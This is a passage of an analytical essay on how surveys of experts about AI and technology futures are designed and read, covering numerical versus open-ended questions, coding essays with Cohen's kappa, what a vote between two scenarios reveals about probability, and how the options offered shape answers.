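Respondents also need some ease with numbers. People who rarely think in probabilities may write "5%" for the chance of human extinction when they mean something far smaller. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone looking for a tiny whole number would write 0 or 1. She also notes that many respondents gave figures above 10%, which are unlikely to mean a near-zero chance. Her argument is persuasive about the median but less so about the precise value of any one answer. In one experiment, a different prompt produced vastly lower figures.

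### The charge of false precision

The oldest objection to numerical forecasts is that they look more exact than the knowledge behind them. Friedman and colleagues quote Mark Lowenthal, who asks in a textbook for intelligence analysts what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". In 2007 America's National Intelligence Council said it used words because numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

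Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to the categories analysts commonly use, and found that this consistently made the forecasts less accurate. If the difference between 60% and 70% were only gut feeling, rounding it away should not have made them worse. It might even have helped, because experts tend to be overconfident and vaguer categories would make their most extreme forecasts more moderate. The ability to make fine distinctions was not limited to highly educated or numerically gifted forecasters.

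The result counters Lowenthal's objection for questions like those in the tournament, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. It doesn't show that AI researchers can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance of something happening by 2060. The tournament's questions resolved within a few years, and its forecasters could learn from their scores.

Advocates can only make a more modest case for numerical probabilities on long-range questions. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace concedes that there is little reason to think the survey's forecasts are highly reliable, and wants readers to treat them as rough estimates. But she argues that governments can't avoid guessing. An official who decides whether to speed up a technology or regulate it carefully is betting on how large its benefits and harms will be, usually without saying so. Grace thinks the stated guesses of many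 well-informed people are often better than the official's unstated guess.

This is a good reason to ask for numbers, but not to quote them without context. A 60% forecast already expresses uncertainty, and a survey can also ask for a range, as LEAP does. Headlines can mislead when they reduce a whole probability curve to one date. The 2023 forecast of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence came with a 10% chance of it by 2027, and an official who heard only the later date would have thought there was plenty of time.

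## The case for open-ended questions

Experts in the LEAP and AI Impacts surveys give numerical forecasts for outcomes that the organisers chose. If organisers overlook an important outcome, experts can't assign it a probability in these surveys or choose it in a scenario pair. Defenders of open-ended canvassing think this is a serious risk with new technologies, where the people who write the questions often know less than the people who answer them.

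### What experts add when they can write

In their sixth round, Pew and Elon asked experts whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) reports that 48% of 1,896 experts thought so and 52% did not. The experts also explained their answers, and many of the explanations don't fit either option.

John Markoff, a science writer at the *New York Times*, complained that the organisers "didn't allow the answer that I feel strongly is accurate", which was that the outcome was too hard to predict. Pew printed his comment among the arguments of the 52%. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejected the premise, calling robots and AI "a false vision of the major economic changes". He pointed out that journalists were losing their jobs because of changes in advertising, and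 shop staff because of online sales. JP Rangaswami, chief scientist at Salesforce, said the nature of work would change radically, but only in economies that had invested in education and technology. Andrew Rens, a lawyer at the Shuttleworth Foundation, argued that companies need customers who can pay, so any country that wants a competitive economy will make sure most of its citizens have jobs.

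A numerical question would have suited Markoff, who could have answered 50%. It would not have captured Shneiderman's objection or Rangaswami's condition unless the organisers had already thought to ask about online shopping or about rich and poor countries separately.

### Open and closed versions of the same question

Survey researchers call a question closed if people pick their answer from a list. They compare open and closed questions in split-sample experiments, which randomly assign each person one version of the question.

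Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran the crime experiment on agreement bias, also conducted some of the classic tests of open and closed questions. In one, they asked Americans what was the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was one of the listed answers, 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% of those who answered in their own words mentioned it.

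Pew found a smaller but still large difference after the 2008 presidential election, when it asked voters which issue had mattered most to their choice. Some heard a list of five issues (the economy, Iraq, health care, terrorism and energy) but could name another. A separate sample heard no list. The results below come from Pew Research Center's *High Marks for the Campaign, a High Bar for Obama* (2008) and *Writing Survey Questions* (2021).

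| Answer | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| The economy, all voters | 58% | 35% |
| The economy, Obama voters | 68% | 50% |
| The economy, McCain voters | 46% | 18% |
| Energy policy | 6% | Under 0.5% |
| Anything not among the five issues | 8% | 43% |

Almost nobody thought of energy policy unprompted, though politicians had argued about it for much of the campaign. The last row matters more for expert surveys because few people who heard the list went beyond it, though they were free to. Krosnick and Presser (2009) write in *Question and Questionnaire Design* that adding an "other" answer generally doesn't work, because people keep to the choices they are given. They warn that if a list omits something many people would have mentioned, even the ranking of the remaining answers can change.

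The list also merged concerns that voters kept separate. Without it, 8% of McCain voters named taxes or the redistribution of income, more than named Iraq or health care. Some voters with the same worry probably chose "the economy" from the list as the closest option. Pew had run a similar experiment after the 2004 election, when exit polls had prompted a debate about how much "moral values" had helped George W. Bush. Half of a sample of 1,203 voters heard the exit poll's seven issues, including moral values, and half heard no list, according to the polling blog Mystery Pollster (2004). Moral values ranked near the top, but their importance relative to other issues depended heavily on the form of the question.

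The experiments don't establish that open answers are the true ones, or that lists lead people to give answers they don't believe. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that split-sample tests of opinion questions measure consistency, not accuracy, so they usually can't show which form of a question is better. A parent who never thinks to write "to think for themselves" may still sincerely rank it first on seeing it in a list. KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?* takes the same view of election polls, explaining that open questions reveal the issues at the front of voters' minds and closed questions also pick up other issues.

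Open questions can mislead too. Schuman and Presser asked people to name the most important problem facing the country, and far fewer answered "crime and violence" when they weren't given a list of answers to choose from. Krosnick and Presser think people saw crime as a local problem and assumed it didn't count, unless they saw it on the list. The open taxi question, which was about how driverless vehicles would change travel, could have a similar problem. An expert who expects mass unemployment among drivers might not mention it because they think the question covers only travel.

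In *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) tested experimentally whether open answers reflect people's important concerns, and found that on balance they do. He argues that closed questions dominate because open ones are costly to analyse, not because open questions have been shown to measure opinion badly. Schuman and Presser were more cautious. In a passage quoted by the publisher Rosenfeld Media, they write that their results did not strongly support the superiority of open questions, but that abandoning them altogether would be "a serious mistake".

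All these experiments asked members of the public about values and priorities. Experts have thought longer about their subject and may be more willing to object to a list of options, as Markoff was. But he could object only because Pew and Elon had given him space to write.

### "Digital Life in 2025"

The largest open-ended exercise in the Pew and Elon series was the sixth-round question about the internet's main effects by 2025. The organisers invited more than 12,000 experts and interested members of the public to take part. Pew Research Center's *Digital Life in 2025* sorts the 1,867 replies into fifteen theses: eight hopes, six worries and one piece of advice, which is to make good choices now.

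Some replies raise possibilities that could not have come up if the question had been whether the internet would be good or bad for society. Ian Peter, an internet pioneer, expected the internet to fragment into separate channels with separate protocols because of security problems and government and corporate policies. Sean Mead, an analyst at the consultancy Interbrand, expected several new networks, some open only to people with verified identities. Randy Kluver, a communications professor at Texas A&M University, called geopolitics the most neglected part of the subject and expected, among other things, cyber-conflict and cross-border political movements.

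Readers will find it harder to learn how common each view was. The organisers write that "most" experts expected a global network of sensors and connected devices, and that "many" saw dangers. They number the theses for convenience, not by rank, and don't say how many experts supported each, so a reader can't tell whether the fragmentation view was common or rare.

The wording of the prompt may also have shaped the answers. Pew Research Center notes that respondents in 2004 were overwhelmingly optimistic, while most in 2013–14 easily identified downsides, and suggests that experts had become more aware of the threats. That may be so, but the 2004 survey had mainly asked for reactions to ready-made predictions, whereas the later prompt asked for effects "good and/or bad". Effortmark's *Book review* quotes a warning from Schuman and Presser that the phrasing of an open question can constrain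 answers in unintended ways.

### Elon's reports on life with AI

Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center now runs the expert surveys without Pew. Essays fill most of its reports, but it still asks closed questions. For its 2025 report, *Being Human in 2035*, experts first answered three sets of multiple-choice questions. One asked whether AI would change "the essence of being human" for better or worse over the next decade. Half expected good and bad changes in fairly equal measure, 23% expected mostly bad ones, 16% expected mostly good ones, 6% foresaw little or no change, and 5% didn't know. The scenario pairs of 2009–11 did not let experts answer that they expected an even mix, expected little or no change, or didn't know. The Center then invited an essay of 500 to 1,000 words. Of the 301 participants, 191 wrote something.

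The 2026 survey was about resilience, or how well people will cope as AI takes a larger part in their lives. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* lists four closed questions on when AI's role will grow significantly, how many human decisions it will influence, and how satisfied and how resilient people will be. On the first, 82% of respondents answered "in the next 10 years or less".

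This survey also produced the best example of experts correcting their questioners. The questionnaire asked what share of people would master each of eight aspects of individual resilience, such as emotional steadiness, digital literacy and adaptability at work. In their essays, many experts argued that individual effort would not be enough and that governments, companies and schools had to act together. Lee Rainie, who directs the Center, calls this "one of the major surprises" in Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026), because he and his colleagues had been thinking about individual resilience when they wrote the questions. If the Center had asked only the eight-part question, it would have published a ranking of personal qualities and missed the experts' main point. It left the results of that question out of the report on the grounds that the essays didn't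 address the eight aspects.

The surprise was partly prompted, however, because the essay question mentioned systems to every writer by asking what actions would reinforce "human and systems resilience". The reported extent of agreement is also doubtful. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) attributes the call for a coordinated response to "the vast majority of expert respondents", but none of the closed questions asked about it, and only 251 of the 386 respondents answered the open question. Even if all 251 had made this argument, they would be 65% of the panel.

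### Turning essays into themes

To count how many experts hold a view, researchers have to code the essays, which means sorting what people wrote into a manageable number of categories. Krosnick and Presser say this requires a coding scheme, more than one person to apply it, and a high level of agreement between the coders. For the hundred taxi essays, the scheme might include the category "expects safer streets", with a rule for essays that predict fewer crashes but more injured cyclists. Two coders would then read all the essays separately and compare their results.

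Simple agreement flatters the coders, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 essays. The first finds the safety prediction in 50 and the second in 45, including 40 that both identify. Both find it absent from another 45, so their observed agreement is (40 + 45) / 100 = 0.85. If each had assigned the same number of labels at random, their expected agreement would be 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

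A rare theme might be the prediction that private driverless cars will make taxis obsolete. If each coder finds it in five of 100 essays, but only two essays are on both lists, the coders agree on 94 essays. Chance alone would give an agreement rate of 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is only about 0.37. This is a problem for defenders of open questions, because the unexpected ideas they most want to collect are often rare, and a high rate of simple agreement can hide how poorly coders identify them.

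Choosing categories also takes judgement. Pew and Elon filed Peter's forecast of a fragmented internet under the hopeful theses, although he blamed security problems and the policies of governments and corporations. Another reader could easily have put it with the worries.

Language models greatly reduce the work of sorting long texts. For the 2026 report, the Center used them to suggest broad themes in more than 300 pages of answers and to help organise the essays, but its researchers made the final choices. They describe the models as "somewhat helpful" in prompting their own thinking. This modest role doesn't show how well a model would code essays itself. A team could test that by having a model and two people code the same essays separately, then checking whether the model agrees with each person as well as the two people agree with each other. The team would need to check agreement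 on each rare theme separately, for the reason just given.

Some writers also use language models to help with their essays. Of 197 who answered a question about this in 2026, 19% said they had used a model somewhat, and 7% said using one had made a significant difference to their response. If several experts get help from similar models, their essays could resemble each other because of the models rather than because the experts share expectations.

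### What essays leave out

An expert who doesn't mention an outcome may still consider it likely. In the 2026 essays, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, argued that preventing human extinction should override everything else, and Mikhail Samin, who co-founded an institute for AI governance, expected people to "stop existing". Most of the others wrote about how people and institutions might adapt, since that was the question, so their silence on extinction doesn't show that they consider it unlikely. Researchers have to ask about it directly to find out, as AI Impacts did in its survey.

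Open-ended questions also give people who write easily more influence than a vote or a numerical estimate would. Anderson and Rainie's summary of the 2026 report lists fifteen "intriguing predictions", three of them from the technology consultant Greg Sherwin. A striking phrase is more likely to reach such a list than a careful estimate, and busy experts may not write an answer at all.

None of the fifteen predictions includes a year or a numerical probability. One is that AI will eliminate solitude, and another is that AIs will "eventually" claim to be conscious and that people will grant them rights. These are worth thinking about, but no scorer could tell when the first had come true, and the second can never be proved wrong because it has no deadline. A few essays are more definite. Salman Khatani, who manages a futures institute in Pakistan, gave society "perhaps five to 10 years" to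 establish new habits before AI becomes too entrenched, but he gave no way to test whether that deadline had been met.

Prompts can make this worse by asking for forecasts and advice together. The 2026 prompt asked what might happen, what capacities people must cultivate and what they must do right now. Much of Anderson and Rainie's summary is an agenda for governments, developers and schools.

### Numbers with written reasons

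One reply to these objections is to ask for a number and a paragraph explaining it. LEAP does this for every forecast, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations to learn why respondents expected fast or slow progress. Experts wrote about 460,000 of those words, and superforecasters and members of the public wrote the rest. The average expert explanation was 92 words.

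Pairing free-text explanations with forecasts addresses several weaknesses of free text. Everyone gives a probability or an estimate for the same event by the same date, so it is no longer ambiguous when an expert's text doesn't mention that event. Fluency also matters less. About 8% of the experts' explanations ran to more than 200 words, so these alone made up at least a sixth of the text, but their length doesn't give the attached forecasts more weight.

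The paragraphs in turn help readers interpret the numbers. LEAP asked what share of sales revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter of the experts expected it to be more than half, and another quarter expected less than 10%. They might disagree about how good AI will become, how long clinical trials will take, or how much help from AI makes a drug "AI-discovered". In the last case, the organisers would need to ask a clearer question.

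Even with written reasons, LEAP can still miss an outcome that nobody asked about, because its experts explain their answers to questions that the organisers chose. A separate open question would help, and its answers could supply options for later surveys. It should probably come first, because Krosnick and Presser advise moving from general questions to specific ones. Elon instead put its closed questions before the essay in both 2025 and 2026. The Center acknowledges that its eight aspects of resilience may have been on experts' minds as they wrote.

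## What a split between two scenarios says about probability

The share of experts who choose scenario A over scenario B doesn't measure how sure they are. If 55% choose A, it doesn't follow that experts give A a 55% chance, though readers may conclude that it does. To see how much a vote share and a probability can differ, assume that exactly one of the scenarios will come true and that every expert votes honestly, choosing A whenever she thinks its probability is above 50%.

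Here are five imaginary panels of 100 experts:

| Credences in A | Vote for A | Mean credence in A |
|---|---|---|
| All at 55% | 100% | 55% |
| All at 49% | 0% | 49% |
| 55 at 51%, 45 at 10% | 55% | 33% |
| 55 at 90%, 45 at 10% | 55% | 54% |
| 55 at 99%, 45 at 45% | 55% | 75% |

The experts in the first panel believe exactly what the reader supposed, yet they all vote for A. In the third panel, most experts choose A, although the panel's average credence in B is about twice its average credence in A. Its average credence in A is even lower than in the second panel, where nobody votes for A.

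The vote share equals the average credence if every expert is certain, because each credence is then 0 or 1 and averaging them is the same as counting votes. The two numbers are close in the fourth panel because its experts are nearly certain. So anyone who reads a vote share as a probability is in effect assuming that the experts have hardly any doubt. LEAP's experts had plenty of doubt, since their own uncertainty accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts.

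### The range of credences behind a vote

In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, the economist Charles Manski (1989) worked out how much we can learn from a yes-or-no prediction. He focused mainly on surveys that ask people what they themselves expect to do, but he notes that the result also covers questions such as whether unemployment will rise or fall.

Let V be the share of experts who vote for A. Their credences in A lie between one half and 1, and those of the other experts lie between 0 and one half. The mean is lowest when everyone is at the bottom of her range and highest when everyone is at the top:

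lowest mean = V × ½ + (1 − V) × 0 = V/2

highest mean = V × 1 + (1 − V) × ½ = (1 + V)/2

If each expert votes for the scenario they consider more likely, a 55% vote for A is compatible with a mean credence in A anywhere from 27.5% to 77.5%. The range is 50 points wide whatever the vote, and surveying more experts doesn't narrow it. Even a 95% vote for A is compatible with a mean credence of 47.5%. A majority vote for A does show that the median credence is above 50%, but not how far above.

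People who overlook this range can see mistakes where there are none. Manski discusses a 1970 survey in which 40.5% of women said they intended to have more children. Over the next five years 34% did, and the demographers who ran the study looked for reasons the women had overestimated. But 40.5% answering "yes" is consistent with an average probability from about 20% to 70%, so the women could have judged their own chances perfectly and still produced that gap.

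Actual outcomes sometimes fall outside even these wide limits. In 1973 a survey asked recent American high-school leavers what they expected to be doing in October 1974. Among the men, 43% expected to be taking academic courses, which sets limits of 22% and 72%, and 33% were taking them when the time came. For vocational courses the limits were 9% and 59%, but only 5% of the men were taking one. Some of them must have misjudged their chances or given an answer other than their best guess.

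If the two scenarios leave out some possible futures, the vote no longer sets a lower limit on the mean credence in A. An expert might give A a 10% chance, B a 5% chance and "neither" the remaining 85%. She still votes for A because she thinks it more likely than B. If all of A's voters reason this way with even smaller probabilities, the mean credence can fall almost to zero. The upper limit doesn't change, since nobody who thinks B more likely than A can give A more than 50%. A 55% vote for A is then consistent with a mean credence anywhere from just above zero to 77.5%.

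This is the usual situation with bundled scenarios, including the taxi pair and the 2011 pair on young people. The lower limit also loosens when experts vote for the future they want, because they may give it almost no chance. If both scenarios can come true together, the upper limit no longer holds either, because an expert who gives A a 90% chance and B a 95% chance votes for B.

Market prices have a milder version of the problem. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005), Manski considers traders who disagree about an event, have fixed budgets and don't mind risk. He shows that a price of π for a contract that pays a dollar is consistent with any mean belief between π² and 2π − π². At 55 cents, the mean belief could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, a range almost as wide as the 50 points a vote leaves. At 95 cents, it must be above 90%, whereas a 95% vote still leaves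 a 50-point range.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2005) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that prices are usually close to traders' mean beliefs in a broad class of models. Their argument depends on traders' attitudes to risk and the spread of their beliefs. A defender of votes could also assume a typical spread of credences and calculate the mean from the vote share. But the survey team would have to ask experts for their credences to check that assumption, which would make the calculation unnecessary.

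### Even splits

A vote close to 50–50 can come from a panel of uncertain experts or from a panel with two confident camps. In 2014, after Pew and Elon's panel split 48% to 52% on AI and jobs, the *Harvard Business Review* ran an article titled *Experts have no idea if robots will steal your job* (Frick, 2014). The headline describes shared ignorance, but the article opens by saying that experts disagree, and the vote is consistent with both descriptions.

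The difference also affects how to read a change in the vote. Suppose both kinds of panel hear the same piece of news, which is one and a half times as likely if A is coming as if B is. By Bayes' rule, each expert multiplies her odds on A by 1.5:

| Panel | Credences before | Credences after | Vote for A before | Vote for A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared uncertainty | 49% and 51% | 59% and 61% | 50% | 100% |
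| Two confident camps | 10% and 90% | 14% and 93% | 50% | 50% |

A newspaper would report a landslide in the first case and no change in the second, even though all the experts in both cases drew the correct conclusion from the same modest evidence.

### What rounding costs

Voting for one of two scenarios amounts to rounding the probability a person assigns to one of two values. Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy such rounding loses, using forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal categories, moved each forecast to the middle of its category and recalculated the Brier scores. With two categories, every forecast became either 25% or 75%.

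The table gives the percentage by which scores got worse, first on the average question and then on the median one:

| Number of categories | All forecasters, average | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, average | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562% | 141.7% |
| Three | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Seven | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |

Rounding hurt the superforecasters' scores most because their original scores were the best. When a forecaster gives 95% to an event that happens, her penalty is 0.05² = 0.0025. Rounding her forecast to 75% raises it to 0.25² = 0.0625, which is 25 times as large but still a fairly good score. Such large relative increases partly reflect how close to zero the original penalties were, so the medians are a better guide than the averages. The median result for superforecasters was still a penalty more than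 twice as large, which is a large loss of accuracy from leaving out a number the forecaster already had in mind.

Ordinary forecasters lost very little with seven categories. Someone who objects to percentages as falsely precise could therefore offer seven categories instead and keep most of the information, at least for forecasts like these, which people made an average of 76 days before a question closed.

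The experiment also favoured votes in one way, because the forecasters first worked out a percentage, which people who only have to pick a side may never do. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomly assign people to different answer scales. But the experiment also put votes at a disadvantage, because Friedman and colleagues rounded and scored individual forecasts. A panel's vote combines many judgements, and a crowd of crude answers can sometimes be more accurate than any one of its members.

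### When the majority is right

The best-known argument for trusting majorities is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. As *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) summarises it, if voters are even slightly competent, the chance that the majority picks the right option approaches certainty as their number grows. If each voter has a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority is right about 84% of the time with 101 voters and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,001, and no voter has to state a probability.

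Election forecasts support this. Some surveys ask people who they think will win, rather than whom they will vote for. Graefe (2014), in *Accuracy of Vote Expectation Surveys in Forecasting Elections*, found that the majority named the winner in 193 of 217 such surveys (89%) on American presidential elections from 1932 to 2012. Over the last 100 days of seven campaigns, these surveys were more accurate than polls, prediction markets, statistical models and expert judgement.

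Even there, the share of people who expect a candidate to win is not a forecast of the candidate's share of the vote. In figures compiled by Rothschild (2011), 87.9% expected Ronald Reagan to win in 1984, when he took 59.2% of the vote, but only 46.3% expected him to win in 1980, when he took 55.3%. PollyVote's *Expectations*, a page on an election-forecasting site, converts expectations into a predicted vote with an equation that Graefe fitted to the 217 surveys and later updated. In that equation, a ten-point rise in the share who expect a candidate to win adds only about 1.6 points to the candidate's predicted vote. There is no comparable set of past scenario votes on technology from which to fit such an equation.

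Condorcet's reasoning also leads to absurd conclusions when applied directly to a panel. Suppose 1,000 experts split 550 to 450 for A, each independently has a 55% chance of being right, and A and B started out equally likely. The odds on A are then (0.55/0.45)¹⁰⁰, or about 500 million to one. A 55% vote doesn't justify those odds, because experts on the same technology read the same papers and talk to each other, so their judgments aren't independent. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives the extreme case, in which all voters always vote the same way and a thousand of them are no more likely to be right than one.

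Shared information also causes problems for averages of probabilities. Suppose A starts at 50% and two experts each arrive at 70%. If they saw the same evidence, 70% is the right answer. If each had separate evidence, someone who knew all of it would put A at about 84%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) explains that the mean then counts the experts' common starting point twice, so it is on average not extreme enough. The Good Judgment Project won its tournament partly by pushing its combined forecasts closer to 0 or 100%. A mean credence describes what a panel believes better than a vote share does, but it isn't necessarily the best forecast.

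### Asking experts to predict the vote

Majority votes may mislead because voters share some of their information. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes finding out how much they share by also asking each person to predict how the others will vote. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

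Their main example is the claim that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no, and also knew that most others would get it wrong. So nearly everyone predicted a large "yes" vote. The actual "yes" vote was smaller than predicted, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer. Most people correctly said yes to a second claim, that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.

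Prelec and colleagues also built a simplified model of the two questions, with ideal respondents who reason perfectly. The averages below follow from their model:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | No | Yes |
| "Yes" vote to expect if it is true | 95% | 67% |
| "Yes" vote to expect if it is false | 67% | 17% |
| Actual "yes" vote | 67% | 67% |
| Credence of "yes" voters in the claim | 67% | 67% |
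| Credence of "no" voters in the claim | 17% | 17% |
| Mean credence | 50% | 50% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The respondents know what share of people would vote for the claim if it were true and what share would if it were false, but they don't know whether it is true. Their predictions of the vote therefore fall between these two shares. The actual vote matches one of them, so it must be above the average prediction if the claim is true and below it if the claim is false.

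The table also poses a problem for advocates of probabilities, because the votes and credences are the same for both claims, although one is false and the other true. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method using only votes and credences can always identify the right answer, even with an unlimited number of ideal respondents. The predicted votes supply the missing information.

Their proof that the surprisingly popular answer is right depends on several conditions:

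- Respondents agree on how people would vote in each possible world and reason correctly from their own evidence.
- Apart from what everybody knows, each person's evidence is independent of the others'.
- The panel is very large, and at least some people vote for the wrong answer.
- With more than two options, those who vote for an answer must also give it a higher probability than everyone else does.

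The method still works if respondents fall somewhat short of the ideal. If some find the prediction too hard and guess 50–50, the result moves closer to the majority's choice. Dishonest predictions are more dangerous, because someone who wants A to win can help it by predicting a low vote for it. Experts with money or reputation at stake in a technology might be tempted to do this. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging it by rewarding truthful answers.

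In tests on 490 questions with known answers, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, compared with 14% fewer on general knowledge. The test on art prices is the closest to technology forecasting. Shown a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once for each person. A panel of engineers who all know that most hyped inventions disappoint could vote down a real breakthrough in the same way.

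Prelec and colleagues also simulated many questions of this kind. Majorities of 90% were right about 90% of the time, but majorities of 55% were hardly better than chance. These figures depend on how the simulation generated its questions, but they are a more believable guide to the reliability of a 55% vote than odds of 500 million to one.

The method has done less well on events that haven't happened yet. Lee, Danileiko and Vi's *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”* lowered its score for one season of American football from 174 correct results out of 256 to 170, slightly below a majority vote of the same self-described experts. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020), Rutchick, Ross and colleagues ran three further tests and found small gains over the majority among people who had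 shown knowledge of the subject. Among those who did best on a political quiz, the method predicted 82.7% of 110 election races correctly, against 79.6% for the majority. For basketball fans the figures were 67.3% and 65.9%. Among students, most of whom knew less about the subject, it predicted football games less accurately than the majority did. Statistical models from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight were more accurate than the method in all three tests. The method can also fail when language models cast the votes, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proposes an inverted version for them.

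Prelec and colleagues recognise that the available evidence may point to the wrong answer. They suggest asking which outcome is more likely "given current evidence", since that is all a panel can know. For a scenario pair, the surprisingly popular method requires only one extra question, about how colleagues will vote. LEAP has asked its experts to predict vote shares as well, in a question with three scenarios for AI in 2030. But the method selects an answer without giving its probability, so a city council deciding whether to retrain its taxi drivers would still have to ask the experts for one.

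## How the options offered change the judgement

An expert may form her view of driverless taxis while she reads the two scenarios, and a different pair of scenarios might lead her to a different view. Manski's limits and the jury theorem both assume that experts already hold their views before they are asked.

A survey team could test whether a scenario pair changes experts' judgement by showing it to a random half of the panel, then asking everyone for the probability that driverless vehicles will carry more than half of taxi passengers in 2035. If the two halves gave similar answers, the pair might still record experts' views badly, but it would not have changed them. If the answers differed, the pair would have changed the views, or at least the probabilities that experts are willing to state.

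An expert's vote can also change when her beliefs haven't. Suppose the taxi pair leaves out road safety, and an expert gives a takeover a 40% chance and no takeover a 60% chance. She votes for no takeover. The team then splits that option into two, one in which the taxis remain a novelty and one in which cities ban them, and she gives each a 30% chance. She now votes for a takeover because it is the most likely of the three options, although she still gives it a 40% chance.

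### Outcomes left off the list

In the classic experiment on missing options, reported in *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram that sorted the possible causes of a car failing to start into seven groups: battery charge, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". People had to imagine 100 such failures and divide them among the groups.

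People with no special training who saw the full diagram put about 8 of the 100 cases under "all other problems". A second group saw a diagram that left out the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Had they kept those causes in mind, they would have put about 47 cases under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there. They assigned most of the cases that belonged to the omitted causes to the causes still shown. Experienced mechanics also put only about half as many cases under "all other problems" as they should have.

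Psychologists disagree about why this happens. People may not think of causes the diagram doesn't show. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and file a faulty ignition under "other engine problems". Or they may trust the diagram, reasonably assuming that whoever drew it included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations, partly by varying how credible the story behind the diagram was. Trust could matter for scenario pairs too, because an expert who respects the organisers may assume their two scenarios are the serious possibilities.

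A scenario pair has no category for everything else, so experts must assign any other future to one of the two scenarios or leave it out. The fault-tree result and Pew's 2008 election experiment both suggest that adding a "something else" option would help less than one might hope. In the Pew experiment, few voters who heard a list of issues named one that wasn't on it.

Survey researchers have tested more directly what happens when a question omits the middle answer. Schuman and Presser asked some Americans whether penalties for using marijuana should be stricter or less strict, and offered others a third answer, "about the same as now". In their experiments on several topics, offering a middle answer typically raised the share who gave it by 10 to 20 percentage points. Among everyone else, the balance between the two sides usually stayed much the same.

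A stable balance between the two sides is only weak evidence that people who prefer the middle have a real leaning, so it gives forced choice little support. If these people picked a side at random, the result should move towards 50–50, but only slightly. Suppose 20% of a panel prefers the middle and the other 80% splits 48 to 32, a ratio of 60 to 40. If the 20% choose at random, they add ten points to each side and the forced result is 58 to 42. Few surveys could distinguish that from 60 to 40.

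An either-or question distorts the results more when more experts hold a middle view. In Elon's 2025 survey on AI and the essence of being human, half of the experts chose the even mix of good and bad changes. The survey didn't withhold that option from a random subset of them, so it isn't clear how they would have answered without it. If they had split evenly between mostly good and mostly bad changes, the share expecting mostly good changes would have risen from 16% to 41%, and the share expecting mostly bad ones from 23% to 48%. Readers would have seen a panel divided into two large camps, even though most of its members belonged to neither.

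### The pull of an even split

When people know little about a question, they tend to give every option the same chance, so their answers depend on how many options they see. This is called partition dependence, and even a small change of wording can produce it. In an experiment Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich published in 2003, some University of Chicago undergraduates judged how likely it was that the following Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the week. Their median answer was 30%. Others judged how likely it was that the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday, and their median was 15%. Both wordings describe the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hottest or it isn't) and the second suggests seven, one for each day.

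A simple model treats the stated probability as a blend of what a person believes and an even split:

r = (1 − w) × p + w × s

An expert's reported probability can be modelled as r = (1 − w)p + ws, where p is her real credence, w is the weight she gives to an even split across the options, and s is the event's share of that split, such as one half or one seventh. Suppose her credence is 0.20 and the weight is 0.4. If the event is one of two options, she reports 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.32. If it is one of four, she reports 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.22.

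The model also allows researchers to estimate w. If two groups hold the same beliefs but see different lists, p drops out when one group's answer is subtracted from the other's:

w = (r₁ − r₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

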